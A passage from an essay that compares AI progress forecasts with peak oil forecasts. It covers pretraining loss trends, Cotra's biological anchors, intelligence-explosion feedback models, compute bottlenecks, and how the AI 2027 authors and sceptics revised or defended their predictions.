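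The labels matter more for forecasts, because people care about when AI will handle work that takes a month or a year. The METR tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data take up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relationship between time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. If f is flat between a week and a month, models will progress quickly from week-long to month-long tasks, but if it is steep, they will take much longer at the same rate of improvement. Extending METR's line to month-long tasks assumes that f is straight over a range where nobody had measured it.

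### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids these difficulties, because measuring how well a model predicts text doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Its trend changed more abruptly than the trend in horizons. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate, but takes less than eight months at the new one.

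OpenAI's series has only 13 models, and the later slope depends entirely on those from 2026. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the better fit proves little by itself. The size of the change is more convincing, but it does not explain the cause. The chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI's models improved because of larger-scale training or better methods.

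Mowshowitz mentions another possible flaw. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress during the flat years. It would not explain the drop in 2026, long after the switch.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note, describes how OpenAI's loss figures depart from their earlier trend while two broader measures of ability, Epoch AI's capability index and a similar one called MCI, do not. METR's researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output before they answer, which loss does not capture. They present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews this kind of note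 less thoroughly than its main reports.

At the end of 2025, a forecaster extending the curve for OpenAI's loss would have seen almost three years of very slow progress, while one extending METR's horizons would have seen rapid and accelerating growth. Oil forecasters faced a similar choice between crude oil production, which had stopped growing for several years, and total liquids, which had not. The loss figures turned out to be the worse guide to what models could do in 2025 because, as Kaplan notes, they leave out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. They may be a better guide to the next few years if developers can apply the same reinforcement learning to much stronger base models, but there is little data yet on how the two combine.

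### Biological anchors

Hubbert's 1956 forecast started from an estimate of ultimate recovery. Its closest parallel in AI is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, usually called "biological anchors" or "bio anchors", which estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI and when developers would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how the forecast has fared.

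Cotra based the estimate of the total on biology, since nobody had built such a system. One anchor was the computing power of a human brain, combined with different assumptions about how far ahead an AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another was all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, or about 10⁴⁵ operations. Cotra weighted five guesses by how plausible each seemed and combined them. The largest training run at the time, for GPT-3, had used about 10²³ operations, which was around twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion) below the combined estimate.

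Cotra then estimated how fast developers were closing the gap. More money buys more chips, better chips do more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Multiplying these yearly improvements gives the growth in "effective compute", g. If g is constant, then

years to reach the target = log(needed/available) / log(g)

The full model was more complicated and gave a range of dates, with a median in the early 2050s.

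The model's dates depend little on its anchors, which were its strangest part and the one critics concentrated on. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the dates, because a target ten times larger delays them by only a year if effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Hubbert's date for the American peak also depended little on his estimate of total recoverable oil.

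Errors in growth rates, however, compound. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI figures that John Crox used in a 2025 review of a later version of the model, the real rate was about 200%. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 14, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by about 59,000.

The error came from thin evidence. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on the other main inputs. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the best program in 2019 needed 44 times less computing than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered the figure, partly because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability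 that nobody can yet measure.

That argument was reasonable, but it led Cotra to adjust the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the image recognition figure she started from accounts for the rest.

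The 200% figure is uncertain. If the gains Patel and Han measured from better data and models multiply, they come to about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or close to 90% a year. That is less than half of Epoch AI's rate but three times Cotra's, so Cotra's figure was too low on either estimate. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments left out reinforcement learning, so the rate for leading models could well be higher than 90%.

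With Epoch AI's numbers, computing grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold. At that rate, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes around 12 years from 2020. With Cotra's figure of 30% a year for algorithms, it takes 18 years. Several smaller errors in the same direction pushed her median later still. Tom Davidson published a later version of the model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When Crox put the new figures into that version, it gave 2030.

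Astral Codex Ten takes this as encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one or two inputs produces a date that matches what many people now expect. But transformative AI has not arrived, so neither date has been tested. Agreement with current opinion is weak support, since current forecasters look at the same growth in computing and algorithms. The corrected model also assumes that the required total was about right, which still can't be checked independently.

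Cotra did get a lot right that was controversial in 2020. She predicted the growth in spending on AI computing and the fall in its price fairly closely, and bet that progress would keep coming from larger training runs and steady improvements in efficiency. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that a new approach would probably make her calculation irrelevant well before the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, no shift that large has happened, though Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. The criticism that now looks most useful came from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weak guesses, such as the algorithmic estimate.

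The report allowed for too little uncertainty. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. One reason, as Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research pointed out, is that the model used fixed values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges that could change over time. A range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic efficiency would have given much more weight to early dates and shown that this input deserved more research than the size of a nematode's brain.

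## What does the record say about forecasts of takeoff?

Depletion raises the cost of producing the next barrel of oil by leaving companies with poorer deposits, while better technology lowers it. Most peak oil forecasters assumed that depletion would soon outweigh technology. Technology kept output growing for much longer than they assumed, though at a higher cost than the optimists expected.

Like forecasts of peak oil, forecasts of takeoff depend on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Researchers find the easy improvements to AI first, so later ones take more work. But once AI does much of the research, each improvement also adds to the research effort. Progress speeds up if that effort grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and otherwise it slows down. Some published estimates imply that progress would speed up and others that it would slow down, so anyone confident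 of either outcome is assuming which effect is stronger, as the peak oil forecasters did.

### The feedback equation

The standard equation for this race comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI can do with a given amount of computing, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c·E^λ·S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. Economists usually expect it to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

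Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles whenever S does. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52%. At r = 1.2, β is 0.5, so the greater difficulty of finding ideas cuts the growth rate by 29%. Together, these effects make each doubling of S take about 7% less time than the last. At r = 0.8, β is 0.75 and the greater difficulty cuts growth by 41%, so each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. After ten doublings, when software is about 1,000 times as efficient, a doubling takes half as long as it did at the start if r is 1.2, and 2.8 times as long if r is 0.8.

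### Estimates of r

In the economy as a whole, ideas quickly get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, which makes r (λ/β) about 0.3. Estimates of r for software are much higher. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses 1.25, a value from a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the same survey found the evidence inconclusive.

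Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI by comparing gains in software efficiency with the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1, but the ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning start well below 1.

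Ho and Whitfill have little faith in these numbers. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. They also measured effort using OpenAI's staff and computing, which gives an r of about 0.96, but that measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the paper-based estimates to calculate how fast a takeoff could be. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, software progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

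That result depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with the usual expectation that researchers get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing at the same time, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The table shows the results of their arithmetic for lower values of λ.

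| λ | r | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Gain in efficiency before progress is ten times faster | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 24% less | About 370-fold | 1.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1.39 | 11% less | About a million-fold | 3 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% less | 10 billion-fold | 5 years |

So an r slightly above 1 does not imply an explosion in practice. Software would have to become 10 billion times as efficient on the same chips, and it might reach a ceiling long before that. Nobody knows where that ceiling is, and its location matters more to a takeoff forecast than ultimate recovery did to Hubbert's peak date.

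The tenfold figure also covers only software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power. If so, software progress ten times faster than today's, with no new chips, would bring overall AI progress to about five times its recent pace.

### Whether computing would hold AI researchers back

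The main objection to all these estimates is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes computing. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of the return to research effort comes from computing rather than labour. If only labour grows, r falls to about a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

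In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies changed their mix of staff and computing as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other, and zero when a company needs both in fixed proportions.

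The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that clever researchers can make up for scarce computing. But the largest models keep growing, and experiments may need to be nearly as large to show what works on them. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run instead of its total computing, the estimate was about zero. In that case, adding AI researchers without adding experiments would produce no further progress.

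The data cannot settle which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. A later estimate suggests that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but they are far enough apart to show that outsiders know little about how AI companies divide their computing.

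A limit on computing could also stop an explosion and still allow very fast progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a common formula in which labour can only partly replace computing. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, which would still fit a year of progress into about 12 days.

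The time it takes to build each AI system is a separate limit. The standard equation leaves it out by treating improvement as continuous, but a better system contributes nothing until it is built, and large training runs can take three months or more. In that equation, S reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that with this delay, that can happen only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the improvements are.

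Ord thinks the time per round will more likely reach a minimum. Progress would speed up while AI replaced slower human work, settle into much faster exponential growth, and eventually level off. He also shows that one cannot tell from returns measured over a limited period whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens at levels of ability nobody has reached. Early oil production was inadequate evidence about the ceiling for the same reason.

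### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has moved its own dates both earlier and later, built the AI Futures Model to turn assumptions like these into dates and speeds. In the model, how fast software improves depends on human and AI coding labour, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better software and more chips produce more capable AI, which then does more of the coding and chooses experiments better.

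In this simulation, takeoff speed is the time between milestones. The starting point is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each forecaster on the team gives a range for the uncertain inputs, and running the model many times with values from those ranges produces a spread of takeoff speeds.

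The team also published a simpler calculation of when the automated coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must therefore grow from 1 times normal speed to 19 times, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If today's speedup is only 1.04-fold, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, the same calculation gives almost four years.

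The full model also has a ceiling, because the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve. The team set the curve's upper limit above 100% because a limit of exactly 100% would leave some tasks to people forever. This is a reasonable judgment, but it builds in an assumption of complete automation that could not have been inferred from data on today's partial automation.

In August 2026 the team updated its forecasting model to include the time needed to retrain an AI before a software improvement can help with research. This reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought there might be more such delays, so he set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulations. He also shortened some of the longest takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips. These adjustments are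 partly guesswork, but some lengthen takeoff and others shorten it.

### AI that does AI research

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the research at leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI uses AI in practically every part of the company, including agents that run code to help train, evaluate and secure future models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models.

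Anthropic's figure is a large change in a few months, and it makes full automation much more plausible. But neither company's report determines r, which measures how progress responds to growing research effort. A company could automate all its research and still find that ideas get harder to find faster than its AI workforce expands.

Partial automation can also speed up work only modestly. If people still had to do the other 74% of Anthropic's work at their usual pace, all the work together would get done only 35% faster, even if AI finished its share instantly. Companies can improve on that by rearranging work, but the tasks that AI does badly will increasingly limit overall speed.

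To estimate r, researchers would need to compare growth in software efficiency with growth in all the inputs that produced it, including the computing that AI researchers use. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no public data on how much companies spend on this computing. That spending is clearly rising fast. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI climbing from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. If efficiency did not improve correspondingly faster, the extra spending would be evidence for a lower r.

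The efficiency figures are not precise enough either. Estimates of recent gains that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from threefold to tenfold a year, depending partly on which parts of training they cover. A threefold gain means doubling about every seven and a half months, and a tenfold gain about every three and a half. At first, a doubling would take 7% less time if r were 1.2 and 11% more if it were 0.8, a difference too small to detect in data like these.

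An early acceleration would not show whether r is above or below 1. Automation adds a great deal of effort at once, so progress would jump in either case, and only later speed up further if r is above 1 or fade if it is below. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 is compatible with either.

Cunningham and colleagues tried a more direct test. They took r to be about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They then calculated that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

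Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive, after its models had gained about 16 points. That is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, and engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But 9% is an average, and the benefit was growing, so the latest points may have added more. The threshold also depends on r, and would fall to about 10% at r = 1.5. METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the effect of better AI on the rate of software improvement the most uncertain part of the model.

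### From automation to explosion

People who expected peak oil to cause collapse also had to assume that production would fall steeply, that substitutes would come slowly and that economies could not adapt. Evidence that old fields were declining supported only part of this argument, and the supply shock of 2026 made oil expensive but did not cause collapse.

I.J. Good made a similar leap in 1965, when he called the explosion he expected from self-improving machines unquestionable. An explosion requires AI to automate nearly all AI research, including deciding what to work on. With computing fixed, r must also stay above 1 for many doublings, and experiments, data and training time must not slow progress too much. The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic provide evidence mostly about automation and much less about the other conditions.

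The gains must also be broad. If training involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, training becomes at most twice as efficient, even if the improved process eventually needs no computing. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, and think progress may accelerate first in work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. A forecast of takeoff could then be right about those fields but wrong about the economy, much as some forecasts were roughly right about conventional oil but wrong about total supply.

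A long list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is, though. If four conditions each have a 70% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 24% if they are independent, but 70% if they always hold or fail together. The conditions for an oil collapse worked against each other, because shortages raised prices and higher prices made substitutes profitable. The conditions for an AI explosion may make each other more likely, since AI that could do all the research might also design cheaper experiments and produce better training data.

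## How have AI forecasters dealt with their own misses?

AI forecasters have mostly been quicker than peak oil forecasters to check and revise their predictions. In 2025, the group behind the best-known short timeline changed its forecast to later dates, and in 2026 it changed it to earlier ones, publishing its reasons each time. Recently, people who expected slow progress have made the larger errors, and some of them have not admitted it. But nearly all the predictions scored so far are about benchmark results or revenue, which are weak evidence of when transformative AI will arrive.

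### What AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which an AI takes over a fictional company's programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. It includes dates and figures so that readers can check the story against events.

The many readers who took 2027 as the authors' forecast were only partly right. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (here, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The authors still considered 2027 the most likely single year.

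A forecast's mode, the single most likely year, can come well before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

After the AI Futures Project published longer timelines at the end of 2025, the Guardian and other newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back his date for when AI might destroy humanity. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing an old mode with newer medians. The group also admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

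Earlier statements support this explanation, although it could look like an excuse because the authors added a note about the mode to the scenario's web page only in November 2025. Kokotajlo had said publicly in February 2025 that his median was 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Still, forecasters can expect readers to remember the year when they name a scenario after it.

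### Later dates, then earlier ones

The group has published its members' past median forecasts for AGI. The April 2026 dates below come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
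| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in January 2025, so it slipped by about three and a half years in one year. Campbell's peak oil dates slipped much more slowly, by at least ten years over a fourteen-year period.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the group's new model with one of the models behind AI 2027, using Lifland's estimates for both. The predicted date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as a leading company's best engineer but much faster, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Disappointing progress explains only a small part of this change.

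About two of those five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had accidentally assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from partly capable AI. Slower projected growth in computing and staff added a year, and counting the computing that experiments need added another. Revised estimates added the last year, of which about seven months came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

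In April 2026 the group reversed direction and shortened its timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one year at 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If the horizon doubles every four months, models will reach one year about six months before they reach three, so this change may account for roughly a third of his shift.

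He had partly anticipated this. In December he wrote that private information pointed to shorter timelines and that he expected his next revision to shorten his own. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should revise immediately, because the evidence is already available.

The largest change came in November. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given only a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human researchers unnecessary, before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

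Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Under their August model, the chance of that had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They listed possible explanations for the model's failure but could not settle on one.

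METR's estimate was uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Someone who accepted the 4% and thought METR's finding was five times as likely with a real speedup as without one should have raised the chance of a real speedup to only 17%. Lifland and colleagues changed their view much more, which makes sense if they never trusted the model that much, and they had always warned others not to. Simpler extrapolations gave them dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, although some used figures that companies had reported about themselves.

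If such a researcher arrives in 2027, the faulty model from April 2025 will have given a more accurate date than its corrected replacement. As with Hubbert's 1970 date for the American peak, a correct date would not show that the reasoning was sound.

### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated how fast each measure in the scenario had moved relative to its predicted pace. The average was about 65%. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, the group averaged within categories before averaging across them. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%.

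The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were on schedule when compared with the original model, but a third too slow when compared with a graph that the authors had shared, which contained an error.

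The weakest result was for uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the authors had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. This is a serious objection, because the scenario's intelligence explosion depends on uplift. The figure is low partly because the authors had cut their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025, so AI had further to go than the scenario assumed.

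Revenue has since exceeded the scenario's forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By then, estimates of the overall pace of progress had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's.

The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on track, but this is weaker evidence because, as they admitted, some were already true when they published. One clear miss was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which they had predicted would be three to nine months but later estimated at two months at most.

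FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed estimates to the scenario's research, was the most conservative of the original forecasters. It expected a superhuman coder in about 2032 because it thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would slow progress. According to its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the others drifted towards FutureSearch's date during 2025, then Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in April 2026. FutureSearch moved only from 2032 to 2031.

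FutureSearch was struck by how closely events resembled the story. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, like the fictional AI, became a formidable hacker as a by-product of learning to code. Other matches are looser. FutureSearch likened the safety sympathisers losing their positions in the scenario to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A long story offers many chances for such matches, so the figures it predicted for particular dates are a better test.

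### Forecasts that were too slow

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour time horizon, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half her median in February. About a month after making the forecast, she called it too low in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

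The arithmetic supported her new guess. If the best model's 12 hours doubled only once in ten months, it would reach 24 hours, but at METR's recent doubling time of 3.5 months it would reach nearly 90. She also looked beyond the uncertain average to individual results. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, though only four of them reliably. Her new guess may prove too high, and METR has so few long tasks that it may be unable to tell.

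Another forecaster reported a similar error in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AIs' time horizons to be about four times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but they were about 20 times as long. On ordinary work inside AI companies, they seemed to be a third to a half as long as METR's.

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, did worse. Todd, a writer on AI who took part in the same forecasting panel, reports that most participants expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it had passed $100 billion by July.

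Todd's own forecasts were better than most but often too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. The biggest miss he describes came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

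These misses partly share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on nearly every benchmark at once. Todd concludes that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

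The results were more mixed in a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the survey's results for 2025. Most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

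| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
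| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Participants forecast most benchmarks well, and their errors included both overestimates and underestimates. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons risks to "high", and it did. They also underestimated revenue, partly because the question used an outdated starting figure. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold.

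Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

### Sceptics who predicted a plateau

Ed Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry, said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not improve much further. In December 2024 he wrote that AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, and in January 2026 he called models basically unchanged from the year before. The programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and found it very poor, with failed predictions that Zitron had made with great confidence. For example, Zitron said Google's boss should be fired for forecasting 500 million users for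 its Gemini chatbot, which later reached 750 million.

Luu quotes a friend who had seen many online comments defending Zitron as "just early", which is also what peak oil forecasters said of themselves. The defense makes even less sense for Zitron, because oil output could still peak later, but nothing that happens later can make it true that models did not improve between 2023 and 2026. Other defenders point to people who exaggerate AI progress. Luu had checked such forecasters too. In 2022 he scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% on a set of predictions for which fans cite 86%.

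The forecasts of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, are harder to fault than those of Zitron, whom Luu chose for his prominence. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says he has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, with price wars, no lasting lead for any company and little profit. He says prices have fallen, competition has increased and profits remain elusive. The growth in revenue is evidence against a "dud", though it does not show that the companies will make money.

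Marcus has been less successful at predicting capabilities. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few who got it right.

However, Marcus does make claims that others can test. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set out ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. He has also twice offered to bet Elon Musk a million dollars. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. As Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that did not happen, and in August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Musk's predictions are the closest parallel in AI to those of Campbell, whose forecast date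 for peak oil kept moving later.

### Revision or rescue

The four questions used earlier for peak oil forecasters also separate the AI Futures Project from Zitron, whose answers here rely on Luu's account.

| Question | AI Futures Project | Zitron |
|---|---|---|
| Failure defined in advance? | Partly | Sometimes |
| Old forecast checked first? | Partly | No sign of it |
| Model changed as well as date? | Yes | No sign of it |
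| Could evidence move it either way? | Yes | Slightly |

The AI Futures Project gave dated figures, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would shorten his timelines if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026 and lengthen them if it only doubled. But the group's forecasts for the main milestones are very hard to refute. Lifland then gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, so almost any arrival date would be compatible with his forecast.

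The group also published its new model in December, two months before it graded the scenario. In November 2026 it announced new dates before it understood why the August model had failed. It took these steps in the wrong order, but it did make the comparisons publicly and changed its reasoning as well as its dates.

Zitron's claim about Gemini was specific enough to be proved wrong, but most of the later predictions Luu found were untestable or not yet due. Zitron acknowledged limited improvement in mid-2026, though Luu says Zitron often contradicts himself. Luu is a hostile reviewer who chose which claims to score, but the user numbers and quotations are easy to check.

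### Compared with the peak oil forecasters

Few peak oil forecasters attached probabilities to their dates, whereas the AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions. AI forecasters also grade their predictions more routinely. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, has scored 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because it doesn't give probabilities, readers can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is good or the predictions were easy.

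The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier, which is an improvement on Campbell, whose dates only moved later. This does not make the forecasts accurate. Within two years, Kokotajlo moved his median years later and then years earlier, so at least one of those moves took him further from the truth.

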